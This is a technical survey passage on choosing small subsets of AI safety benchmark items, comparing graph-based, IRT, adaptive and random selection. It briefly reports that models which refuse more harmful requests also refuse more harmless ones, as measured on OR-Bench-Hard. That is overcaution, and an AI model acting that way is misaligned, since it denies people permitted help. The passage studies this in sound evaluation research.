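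The result for groups also gives a bound for single items if we define a group for each model as the items it passes. The group's share of the suite is then the model's score. For $M$ models, the theorem guarantees a subset of at most $\log(4M)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ items on which every score is within $\varepsilon$ of its full value. For AIR-Bench's 82 models and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is about 1,160 items, compared with 1,620 for a random sample to achieve the same accuracy with 95% probability. Any two models whose full scores differ by more than 10 points would keep their order.

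The guarantee covers only the 82 models whose answers define the groups, and Procaccia and colleagues prove no such guarantee for new models. They expect a chosen subset to work reasonably well in the short term, and recommend selecting a new one when the models change substantially.

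## Choosing test items from a graph of similar prompts

If evaluators choose test items using past models' answers, the subset may not suit future models, and a new suite has no past answers to use. Choosing items by prompt text alone avoids both problems. The proximity-graph method of Kjorvezir and colleagues does this, and it is the most similar to graph condensation among methods for shrinking language-model tests. It treats prompts with similar embeddings as redundant, so one can represent the others.

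### Seven prompts by hand

The method joins prompts whose embeddings lie within the threshold $\theta$ of each other and looks for the largest set with no two joined, called a maximum independent set. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the method keeps prompt $i$ and 0 if it drops it. The problem is then

$$\max \sum_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \ \text{ for every edge } (i,j).$$

Here is an invented suite of seven prompts, with the answers of two models (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe):

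| Prompt | Request | Neighbours | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick a door lock | 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Open a door lock without the key | 1, 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Open a locked car without the key | 1, 2, 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Start a car without the key | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Forge a signature | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | Forge a doctor's note | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | Insult a colleague | none | 1 | 1 |

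A greedy algorithm repeatedly keeps the prompt with the fewest remaining neighbours and drops those neighbours. It starts with prompt 7, which has none. Prompts 4, 5 and 6 have one neighbour each, so it breaks the tie by choosing the lowest number, keeps 4 and drops 3. Prompts 1 and 2 are now each other's only neighbours, so it keeps 1 and drops 2. Finally, it keeps 5 and drops 6, which leaves prompts 1, 4, 5 and 7.

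No larger set is possible here, because the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 can each contribute only one prompt, and prompt 7 adds a fourth. On large graphs the greedy algorithm can miss the largest set, and no known algorithm finds it quickly in every case. But the greedy set always contains at least $\sum_i 1/(d_i+1)$ prompts, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of prompt $i$. For these seven prompts the sum is 3.4, so the greedy set must contain at least four.

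The method guarantees that any two kept prompts are more than $\theta$ apart. Because the set is as large as possible, every dropped prompt also has a kept neighbour, or the method could have added it. These are facts about distances, not about scores. On all seven prompts, P scores 0.86 and Q scores 0.71. Four different sets have the maximum size, and they disagree about the two models:

| Kept prompts | Model P | Model Q |
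|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 5, 7 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1, 4, 6, 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2, 4, 5, 7 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2, 4, 6, 7 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Only the last of the four maximum sets ranks the models in the right order, and the greedy algorithm happened to find the one that reverses it. Prompt 3, which has the most neighbours, is in none of the sets, so none would reveal a model that fails only on that prompt. Someone who knew the answers could also pick whichever set favoured their own model. Kjorvezir and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend that benchmark curators fix and publish all the settings before testing.

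### What happens as the threshold rises

Kjorvezir and colleagues tried the method on four benchmarks from HELM Capabilities, a public leaderboard with results for 66 models. All four test capability rather than safety. GPQA has 446 graduate-level science questions, and IFEval has 541 tests of following instructions. They used 1,000 prompts each from MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics). They varied the embedding model, the distance measure, the threshold and the algorithm for finding the set, for a total of 2,558 configurations.

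These are the averages at each threshold. The last two columns give the average error in a model's score, in percentage points, for the graph method and for random subsets of about the same size.

| Threshold (percentile of distances) | Prompts removed | Average number kept | Spearman's rho | Score error, graph | Score error, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 64–72% | 231 | 0.98 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
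| 20th | 74–82% | 154 | 0.97 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 50th | 87–93% | 68 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| 80th | 94–97% | 28 | 0.82 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| 90th | 97–98% | 17 | 0.75 | 10.3 | 8.7 |
| 95th | 98–99% | 11 | 0.67 | 12.2 | 9.7 |

Only the strictest threshold comes close to a one-percent suite, and its rankings are poor. But much of the drop in ranking quality must come from the small number of prompts, since no set of eleven questions can separate 66 models well. One percent of AIR-Bench is 57 items, which is closer to the number kept at the 50th percentile than at the 95th. The percentage removed is therefore a poor basis for comparing benchmarks of different sizes.

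Even the mild thresholds connect prompts that are far from identical. At the 20th percentile, a prompt in a benchmark of 1,000 has about 200 neighbours on average.

The top of the ranking changes more than rho indicates. Kjorvezir and colleagues compare the top five models on the full and reduced benchmarks by dividing the number of models in both top fives by the number in at least one. Four shared models give a score of 0.67, three give 0.43 and two give 0.25. The average was 0.68 at the 10th percentile and 0.29 at the 95th.

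Two of the algorithms involve random choices, so the study ran each of them several times and measured how well the resulting rankings agreed. It used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was at least 0.90 in 85% of these configurations, so a second run usually gives nearly the same ranking. Repeatable rankings can still be inaccurate, though. In 7.5% of the configurations, W was at least 0.90 but the correlation with the full ranking was below 0.70.

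### Random subsets of the same size

Kjorvezir and colleagues recommend the 20th percentile with a large embedding model, Qwen3-8B. They compared the result on each benchmark with 1,000 random subsets of exactly the same size. In each cell below, the graph method comes first and the typical random subset second:

| Benchmark | Prompts kept | Spearman's rho | Top-five overlap | Score error (points) |
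|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 116 of 446 | 0.975 / 0.980 | 0.43 / 0.69 | 4.8 / 2.8 |
| IFEval | 200 of 541 | 0.976 / 0.977 | 0.43 / 0.73 | 2.7 / 1.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 284 of 1,000 | 0.985 / 0.992 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 3.6 / 1.6 |
| Omni-MATH | 332 of 1,000 | 0.996 / 0.996 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 4.8 / 1.4 |

Random subsets had only slightly higher rank correlations than the graph method. On GPQA and IFEval, the graph method replaced two of the top five models even though rho was above 0.97. Its score errors were about two to three times as large as those of random subsets. The median of all 2,558 configurations had a higher rho than only about 16% of random subsets of the same size.

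Random subsets do well because the full score counts every prompt equally, so topics with many similar prompts have a large weight. A random draw keeps these weights on average, while the graph method is designed to reduce the weight of such topics. On MMLU-Pro, it cut the share of mathematics prompts from 12.5% to 5.6% and raised the share of biology prompts from 5.9% to 12.3%.

Changing the mix of problems can distort models' scores with little effect on their ranking. At the 90th percentile, the recommended settings kept 42 Omni-MATH problems, which were easier than average by the benchmark's own ratings. The models' scores on these problems were off by 16.3 points, compared with 4.8 for random subsets, but the rank correlation (rho) was 0.97 for both.

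Kjorvezir and colleagues see the more even mix of topics as the method's distinctive benefit. On the three benchmarks with topic labels, its subsets were more balanced than at least 92% of random ones. Balance could be useful in a safety suite that has many near-copies only because of how its designers happened to write it. But AIR-Bench already labels every prompt with a risk category, so an evaluator can draw equal numbers from each. In the study, drawing as equally as possible from each topic gave better balance than the graph method, and rho was at least as high on all three benchmarks.

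The graph method protects against very unlucky draws. With only 10 GPQA questions, the worst of 1,000 random subsets had a rho of 0.19, compared with 0.69 for the graph method. The median random subset, however, reached 0.81.

### What neighbouring prompts have in common

Redundancy in the text matters for a test only if models respond to similar prompts in similar ways. To check this, Kjorvezir and colleagues paired each dropped prompt with its nearest kept prompt and counted how many of the 66 models got the same result on both, either right twice or wrong twice. They then replaced the neighbour with a random prompt from the same category that an almost equal share of models had solved. At the 20th percentile, the results were:

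| Benchmark | Same result on neighbours | Same result on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Agreement of 58% is not much above the roughly 50% we should expect for two unrelated prompts that are each solved by half the models. Almost none of the agreement depends on the two prompts being close together. The embeddings do contain useful information about topic, since 95% of dropped prompts on GPQA had a neighbour from the same category, compared with 37% for random pairs. They contain less about difficulty. Across the four benchmarks, the share of models that solved a prompt had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.21 with the share that solved its neighbour. Compared with a control prompt matched on topic and difficulty, a neighbour adds at most half a point of agreement. With a stricter threshold, at the 10th percentile,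 the difference was still no more than 0.4 points.

Kjorvezir and colleagues compared all pairs of prompts in each benchmark and found that closer pairs usually got somewhat more similar results than their difficulty predicts. The link was weak, with a correlation never above 0.23.

These findings weaken the premise that a model's failure rate changes little between similar prompts, which the kernel error bound needs to be useful. Suppose a suite consists of 100 pairs of prompts, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0 between pairs, and the reduced suite keeps one prompt from each pair. The distance between the average features of the two suites (the MMD) is then about 0.022. If a model fails both prompts in 21 pairs, its failure function has a norm of 4.7, and the bound limits the error to about 0.11. A model that fails exactly one prompt in each of 42 pairs has the same 21% failure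 rate, but the norm is 14.9 and the bound rises to 0.33.

The second model gets the same result on 58% of the pairs, about the average agreement on GPQA. The looser bound is justified because the model's failure rate, 21% on the full suite, would be 42% on the reduced suite if all 42 failures were on kept prompts and zero if they were all on dropped prompts.

Some of the disagreement between neighbouring prompts may be noise, since the comparison uses only one recorded result per model and prompt. A model's underlying success rate could vary smoothly across similar prompts even though its single answers don't. But the error from noise depends on how many prompts the evaluator keeps, not on where they lie in the embedding space. So whether the disagreement is noise or real, spacing the prompts out gains little over drawing them at random.

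### Other selectors that use only the text

The weak result is not peculiar to independent sets. Kjorvezir and colleagues ran four other selectors with the same embeddings and subset sizes. One was k-center, which Jin and colleagues had also tried on training graphs. SemDeDup groups the prompts into clusters and removes near-duplicates within each. K-means and k-medoids form as many clusters as there are prompts to keep and choose a central prompt from each, so they take more prompts from crowded regions. These are averages over the four benchmarks:

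| Selector | Rho, 20th percentile | Score error (points) | Rho, 95th percentile | Score error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum independent set | 0.983 | 4.0 | 0.829 | 9.7 |
| K-center | 0.982 | 3.3 | 0.836 | 8.5 |
| SemDeDup | 0.983 | 3.1 | 0.794 | 9.2 |
| K-means | 0.984 | 2.1 | 0.827 | 8.7 |
| K-medoids | 0.987 | 2.1 | 0.828 | 8.7 |
| Random | 0.986 | 1.9 | 0.850 | 8.0 |

At the 20th percentile, the first three selectors, which pick prompts that are far apart, have the largest score errors. K-means and k-medoids roughly preserve the full benchmark's weights and perform similarly to random draws. At the 95th percentile, random draws do best on both measures.

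Yao and colleagues reached a more favourable result in July 2026 with facility location, a greedy coverage method. They selected between 70 and 200 of 61,498 prompts from 35 capability benchmarks and tested 18 models. With 200 prompts (0.3%), the average relative error within each of five capabilities was 11% for facility location, 14% for a clustering method, 15% for k-center and 17% for random selection. With 80 prompts, facility location had an error of 14%, but clustering (25%) and k-center (29%) did worse than random selection (21%).

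Several differences between the studies may explain why careful selection helped here. Yao and colleagues give every benchmark within a capability equal weight, however many prompts it contains. A random draw from the whole pool would take about a fifth of its prompts from MMLU-Pro and could miss small benchmarks. Their method sets the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero, which favors selections that cover many benchmarks. That rule is not the whole explanation, because a version without it also beat random selection.

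The method also depends on model answers, not just the text of the prompts. Yao and colleagues used the answers of 12 models to tune how many similarities to keep for each prompt, then tested the selection on the other six models. They report errors in scores rather than rank correlations, so their results don't establish that the models keep the same ranking.

A safety suite assembled from several benchmarks would have the same imbalance. The six suites that Spagliardi and colleagues studied contain 19,902 items. A random 1% sample would include about 114 items from SafetyBench and one from SimpleSafetyTests. An evaluator who wants all six to count equally should first allot the same number of items to each, which requires no embeddings.

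*Less Is More* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation (rho) of 0.98 after keeping a tenth of a telecommunications test. Song and colleagues trained a small language model on telecommunications questions, used it to embed 109,043 test questions, and sampled from 100 clusters. The correlation covers only five models, and their comparison sample puts those five in the same order. The selected tenth contains about 10,900 questions, and a random sample of that size would have a standard error of no more than half a point. The scores from Song and colleagues' selection were off by more than a point for two of the five models.

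### From capability questions to safety prompts

Nobody appears to have published a test of the proximity-graph method on safety items. Spagliardi and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing items from their six suites, but all eight use models' answers or random draws. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) describes a method that selects image-and-question pairs for diversity, but also for how well they separate models and whether they elicit harmful answers.

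The results on capability benchmarks may not carry over, because safety prompts can be much more repetitive. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of the prompts in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, were near-identical to another prompt at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Removing near-copies might therefore shrink a safety suite with less loss than removing distant neighbours from GPQA.

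A percentile threshold is badly suited to this task. At the 20th percentile, a fifth of all pairs get an edge whether the suite contains hundreds of copies or none. With a fixed similarity threshold, such as 0.95, the number of dropped prompts would depend on how many close copies the suite contains.

However, even close versions of a harmful request are not interchangeable. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models 370 harmful requests in their standard wording and in four others, including a paraphrase, a Chinese translation and an indirect question. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the standard wording but an unsafe answer in at least one other version. Random variation is an unlikely cause, because no safe answer became unsafe when they repeated the standard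 wording five times for two of the models.

Wording also affected the order of the models. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate of unsafe answers of the five models on the standard requests (18.9%), but the second lowest on the indirect versions (6.8%). If an embedding model places versions of a request close together, the graph method keeps one and drops the rest, and its objective does not favour the version that exposes a model's weakness. Kjorvezir and colleagues warn that aggressive pruning may omit rare but important cases, especially in safety-critical evaluation.

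A direct test would take little computation because response matrices for safety suites already exist. Kjorvezir and colleagues embedded all four capability benchmarks with three large models in 53 minutes on two graphics processors, and their greedy algorithm ran on a graph of 1,000 prompts in under a second. For AIR-Bench, a researcher could check how often the 82 models give equally safe answers to a base prompt and its two rewordings, then compare the graph method with random sampling and with sampling equally from each risk category.

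## Choosing safety test items from the answers of past models

Similar wording between two test items does not reliably predict whether a model will pass both or only one. A response matrix records which items each past model passed, so an evaluator can use it to look for the items whose results best predict the rest of the suite. The main tools for this come from educational testing, where examiners use past students' answers to decide which questions to ask.

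### Difficulty, discrimination and information

Item response theory (IRT) describes each model by one number, its ability $\theta$, and each item by two, its difficulty $b$ and its discrimination $a$. Spagliardi and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues both use the two-parameter version, in which a model passes an item with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes that item half the time. The probability of passing rises more steeply around that point when the item's discrimination is higher. In a safety suite, "ability" means the tendency to give answers that the suite counts as safe, and a difficult item is one that most models fail.

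An answer is most useful when its outcome is hard to predict. The Fisher information of an item measures this:

$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

As Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) note in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, it peaks at $a^2/4$, where ability equals difficulty. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of a model's estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Here are three invented items:

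| Item | Discrimination | Difficulty | Information at ability 0 | Information at ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

For a model with an ability of 0, one item like X gives as much information as 16 items like Y. Item Z discriminates as sharply as X, but this model would fail it 98% of the time, so asking it adds little information.

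Software estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together by looking for the values that make the response matrix most probable. The calculation assumes that a model's answers are independent of each other once we know its ability. For AIR-Bench, it also has to estimate 11,388 parameters for the 5,694 items from the answers of only 82 models.

With so few models, some items will separate the safer from the less safe ones perfectly by luck, and the best-fitting discrimination for such an item is infinite. Information grows with the square of discrimination, so a selection rule tends to favour these items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. On AdvBench, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. On HarmBench, they kept 38%. Adding a prior, which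 pulls extreme estimates towards typical values, raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test gives every model the same items. The simplest way to choose them is to add up each item's information over all calibration models and keep the items with the highest totals. This can waste items on the most common ability level. Suppose three calibration models have an ability of 0 and one has an ability of 2, and the evaluator can keep two items out of X, a copy of X, and Z. Under this rule, the evaluator keeps X and its copy, which provide almost no information about the fourth model.

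Spagliardi and colleagues therefore also tried a greedy rule, which they call marginal Fisher information:

1. Fit the IRT model to the calibration models' answers.
2. For each unused item, calculate the standard error that every calibration model would have if the test included it.
3. Add the item that makes the sum of these standard errors smallest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the test is long enough.

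In the example, this rule picks X and then Z, which gives a total standard error of 3.9 instead of 4.8. A stricter version sorts the items into four bands of difficulty and picks items from each band in turn.

An adaptive test chooses different items for each model. Hofmann and colleagues adapted this procedure from school examinations:

1. Start with an estimated ability of 0, the average.
2. Give the model the unused item with the most information at the current estimate.
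3. Score the answer and update the estimate to the most probable ability given all answers so far, assuming that abilities follow a standard normal distribution.
4. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

With the three invented items, every model starts with X. Passing X raises a model's estimate to 0.52, where Z is the most informative item, and failing X lowers it to −0.52, where Y is the most informative. If a model passes both X and Z, its estimate rises to 1.53. If it passes X but fails Z, its estimate falls only from 0.52 to 0.47, because it was likely to fail such a hard item anyway.

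An adaptive test gives different items to different models, so their pass rates can't be compared and the test ranks them by estimated ability instead. It also takes longer to run, because it has to score each answer before choosing the next item. A fixed test works with ordinary evaluation software and can be given to every model at once.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the adaptive procedure on six capability benchmarks, using 102 models for calibration and versions of six other models saved during training. On MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, it beat random selection with one-fiftieth as many items. Scoring by ability made the results better at predicting ranks on a related benchmark, and choosing items adaptively made them fluctuate less between successive saved versions.

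### Selecting without an ability scale

Other methods use the response matrix without assuming that models lie on a single scale. *Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) groups items that models tend to answer with similar confidence, keeps the most central item of each group and weights it by the group's size. In the invented suite of eight items, models A to D give the same answers to items 2 and 5, and the same answers to items 3 and 7. Dropping items 5 and 7 and counting items 2 and 3 twice therefore reproduces all four scores exactly. A fifth model that passed item 2 but failed item 5 would break this pattern. Vivek and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if new models share the correlations of the old ones.

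Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, instead keep the items on which models disagree most. Their argument starts with a model picked at random and its answer to one item. If every model has a different score, then information about which model answered is also information about its score, and they prove that an item gives more of it the more the models' predictions differ. For fixed answers of 0 or 1, the information is

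$$H(p) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of models that pass. It is highest when half of them do.

The proof covers one item at a time, so the rule can choose items that overlap. In the invented suite, exactly half the models pass item 3 and half pass item 7, so the rule would choose those two. But A and B pass both and C and D fail both, so item 7 adds nothing to item 3. The formula also ignores which half passes. An item that only A and D passed would get the same rating as item 3, although it gives the least safe model the same result as the safest.

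On MMLU, Rubinstein and colleagues kept 100 of about 14,000 questions and reached a rank correlation of 0.987 with the full test, compared with 0.916 for the plain score on random questions. The average error in a model's estimated score fell from 3.45 points to 1.07. Part of the gain comes from a second, small model that they train to predict the full score from the pattern of outputs. This predictor cut the error to 1.81 points even with random questions. The method needs the probability that a model assigns to each answer option, so it doesn't apply directly to free-text answers that a judge scores.

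Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, deal with overlap between items explicitly. Their selection rule, minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), works as follows:

1. Measure how much each item's results reveal about the models' full scores, and start with the item that reveals most.
2. For every other item, divide this relevance by the average amount of information it shares with the items already chosen.
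3. Add the item with the highest ratio, and repeat.

Once item 3 is in the test, item 7 gets a low ratio. Bowyer and colleagues then predict the full score with kernel ridge regression, which can give a pair of answers more or less weight than the two have separately. With 30 calibration models and 5% of the questions, this combination gave smaller errors and better rankings on yes-or-no benchmarks than the alternatives they tried. Adding the same regression to anchor points also improved their results considerably, so, as with DISCO, a good share of the benefit comes from prediction rather than from the choice of items.

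Another method is to search directly for a good subset. EssenceBench, from *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), first removes items whose wording or results nearly duplicate an earlier item. A genetic algorithm then starts from random subsets, combines those that best predict the full scores, makes small random changes, and repeats. Finally, EssenceBench ranks items by how much they contributed to the best subsets and searches again within groups of high-ranking, low-ranking and random items. With 150 MMLU questions, about one percent of the test, the typical error was 1.4 points, compared with 2.1 for random questions. With one percent of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it was 1.6 points, compared with 1.8 for random questions.

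*Towards Optimal Evaluation Efficiency for Large Language Models* (Li and Xiong, 2025) used a simpler search that swaps one item at a time. Both this search and random sampling had smaller errors than grouping items by response pattern.

All these methods need a supply of calibration models. DISCO reached its 0.987 with 382 of them, but with 30 it fell to 0.844, below the 0.916 for the plain score on random questions. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used only ten. With 50 of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, random selection gave a rank correlation of 0.917, anchor points 0.840, and a method combining IRT with clustering 0.896. The paper's own method reached 0.938 by grouping questions by the calibration models' internal activations instead of their answers. This requires open calibration models, though the tested models can be closed.

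### Six safety suites

Spagliardi and colleagues ran the most direct test of these methods on safety items. For each of their six suites, they held out 10 models, used the rest for calibration, and compared how those 10 ranked on the reduced and full suites. They averaged the results over 70 to 100 random splits. Because probabilities aren't available for closed models, they simplified anchor points and DISCO to use only pass or fail, and left out DISCO's predictor.

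The table gives the rank correlations at two sizes for each suite. The first is the smallest size at which the adaptive test reached 0.90, except on SafetyBench, where it never did. The second is the last size before random selection matched the adaptive test. The fixed test uses the greedy rule.

| Suite | Items kept | Adaptive | Fixed | Anchor points | DISCO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
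| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 (0.1%) | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| | 38 (0.7%) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 (5%) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| | 260 (26%) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| HarmBench | 9 (2%) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| | 17 (4%) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 68 (0.6%) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
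| | over 3,000 (over 26%) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 (20%) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| | 63 (63%) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 78 (6%) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| | 234 (18%) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

On AIR-Bench, only six answers per model, a thousandth of the suite, give a correlation of 0.91. However, six yes-or-no answers can produce at most 64 different results, so they can't separate all 82 models. If every model in a ranking of ten swapped places with a neighbour, the correlation would be 0.94, slightly better than 0.91. Neighbours among ten randomly held-out models are also seven or eight places apart, on average, in the full ranking of 82. Six items are enough to tell very safe models from very unsafe ones, but not to choose between two similar models.

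The advantage over random items also disappears quickly. At 38 items, random selection is within 0.02 of the best method, and by about 50 items, just under one percent of AIR-Bench, the methods have converged. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that the suite has only a few highly discriminating items. Careful selection picks them all early, and larger random samples start to include them by chance.

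On the other suites, an adaptive test needs between 4% and 20% of the items to reach 0.90. The percentage depends mostly on the size of the suite, since the number of items used ranges only from 17 to 78. A target of one percent is therefore easy to meet on a suite of 5,694 items but unrealistic on SimpleSafetyTests, where it would leave a single prompt.

On HarmBench, random items work as well as the adaptive test. On SafetyBench, careful selection helps only at very small sizes. With 19 items, the IRT methods reach about 0.71 and random selection reaches 0.46. But random selection reaches 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test is still below 0.90 at 3,000. The problem must be item selection rather than the ability scale, because random items scored by estimated ability also reach 0.97 at the largest size. Taking items evenly from the four difficulty bands raised the fixed test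 from 0.68 to 0.84 at 68 items, so the most informative items probably cover too narrow a range of difficulty. Calibration may also be too weak, since holding out 10 models leaves only 19 to fit 11,435 items.

Spagliardi and colleagues suggest predicting the benefit of adaptive testing from how much discrimination varies between items, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. This works for AIR-Bench (0.92), which has a few excellent items and many poor ones. But SimpleSafetyTests gains a lot from selection despite having the lowest value (0.46), while HarmBench (0.61) gains nothing. Comparing a selected test with a random one on held-out models is more reliable and requires no new answers.

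### Abilities above the ceiling

IRT also appears to separate models with nearly the same score on a suite. On the Anthropic Red Team suite, the 67 models that score above 0.95 have estimated abilities from 1.19 to 6.06. A model scoring 0.957 and one scoring 0.999 can be nearly five units apart in estimated ability.

Much of this stretch comes from the change of scale. On 1,000 items, the two scores correspond to 43 failures and one failure, so the odds of passing are about 22 to 1 for one model and 999 to 1 for the other. The natural logarithms of these odds differ by 3.8. A similar stretch would appear without any estimates of item difficulty or discrimination.

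What IRT adds is a different weight for each item. When all models answer the same items, the estimated ability in the two-parameter model depends on the answers only through

$$\sum_j a_j x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if the model passes item $j$ and 0 if it fails. This is a count of passes weighted by discrimination. Two models with ten failures each can therefore get different abilities, but only because they failed items with different discriminations. The difficulty of those items makes no difference.

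An item's discrimination measures how well its results agree with the general order of the calibration models, not how much harm an unsafe answer could do, so the weighted count is not necessarily a better measure of safety. Only the safest model fails item 8 of the invented suite, so the item would get a low discrimination, and the failure would hardly count even if the item asked for instructions to make a nerve agent.

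The estimates at the top are also imprecise. A model that fails one of 1,000 items could easily fail none or three of another 1,000 like them, and a single mistake by the judge has the same effect as a real failure. The units are doubtful too, because under the standard normal distribution that the calculation assumes, fewer than one model in a billion would have an ability of 6.06 or higher.

Spagliardi and colleagues report that ability and score rank the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97 on every suite. This confirms that the ability scale is sensible overall, but it can't show that the extra distinctions among the best models are real. An evaluator could test those distinctions by estimating abilities from half of the items and checking whether the top models keep the same order on the other half.

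### Eight benchmarks, three abilities

A single ability scale makes sense only if the items measure one thing. To test this across their eight benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate IRT model to each, which gave each of the 134 models eight ability scores. They then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations between those scores.

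One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues settled on three:

| Factor | Benchmarks | What they reward |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB | Refusing harmful requests |
| | OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Answering harmless requests that look harmful |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | True answers; refusing harmful requests |
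| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Refusing harmful requests; handling health questions that may be harmful in context |

The clearest finding is that existing models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, and both correlate negatively with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.77 and −0.67. The negative correlations leave roughly half of the variation unexplained, so some models do better on both kinds of request than the trend predicts.

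The truthfulness and refusal strictness factors are almost uncorrelated (0.01). Contextual harm has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness, and the evidence that it is a separate factor is weaker. A standard measure of fit, which should be at least 0.95, is 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. But when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted all the items at once, two factors did better on one criterion, and they consider it firmly established only that there are at least two.

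The third factor, which links AdvBench with Health-ORSC, may also partly reflect how models phrase refusals. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks that a program scores by searching for set phrases. AdvBench consists of plainly harmful requests, so we might expect it to group with HarmBench instead. Scoring AdvBench and Health-ORSC again with a judge model would test this explanation.

### Seventy-five fixed items or ten adaptive ones

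Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then built a fixed test of 25 items for each factor, 75 items in all, or 1.5% of the suite. They calibrated on three quarters of the models, tested on the rest, and repeated this over 20 random splits. The random tests took the same number of items from each benchmark and used the same regression to predict full scores, so any difference comes from the choice of items.

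| Factor | Rank correlation, selected | Rank correlation, random | Score error, selected | Score error, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| Truthfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.041 | 0.048 |
| Contextual harm | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.065 | 0.067 |

Selecting items improves the ranking for truthfulness the most and barely improves the one for contextual harm. Even for truthfulness, the selected items give a correlation of only 0.83, so 25 items are too few to rank models reliably on that factor.

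Adaptive tests can be even shorter. About ten adaptively chosen items predict the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, and their model rankings correlate with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94. At 25 items, the reduction in error is only 4% to 21%. At 50 items, random selection predicts the full score at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

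The advantage lasts longer for a combined score across all eight benchmarks, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed. An adaptive test of 25 items ranks the models with a correlation of 0.92, which random selection reaches at roughly 75 to 100 items. Its score error is 22% lower than that of 25 random items, and random selection needs about 55 items to match that error. The fixed test beats random selection up to about 50 items, then falls behind. At 51 items, which is 1% of this suite, a fixed selection has lost most of its advantage, and an adaptive one saves perhaps a few dozen answers per model.

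For items that are inexpensive to run, this saving would exceed the cost of calibration only after many new models had been tested. Calibration with 192 models and 5,255 items takes about a million answers. Both studies could limit this cost only because their items are single prompts, and Spagliardi and colleagues used published answers for four of their six suites.

### One ranking needs weights

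Because refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones pull in opposite directions, the order of two models can depend on how much each counts. Take two invented models:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 40% |
| Lenient | 80% | 90% |

The strict model scores higher overall only if refusing harmful requests makes up more than about 77% of the combined weight. Five of the eight benchmarks consist of harmful requests, 2,732 in total, and OR-Bench-Hard has 1,318 harmless ones. Averaging by item is no more neutral than averaging by benchmark, and the two methods rank the models differently. If every item counts equally, harmful requests get 67% of the weight and the lenient model wins by 83% to 77%. If every benchmark counts equally, harmful requests get 83% of the weight and the strict model wins by 86% to 82%.

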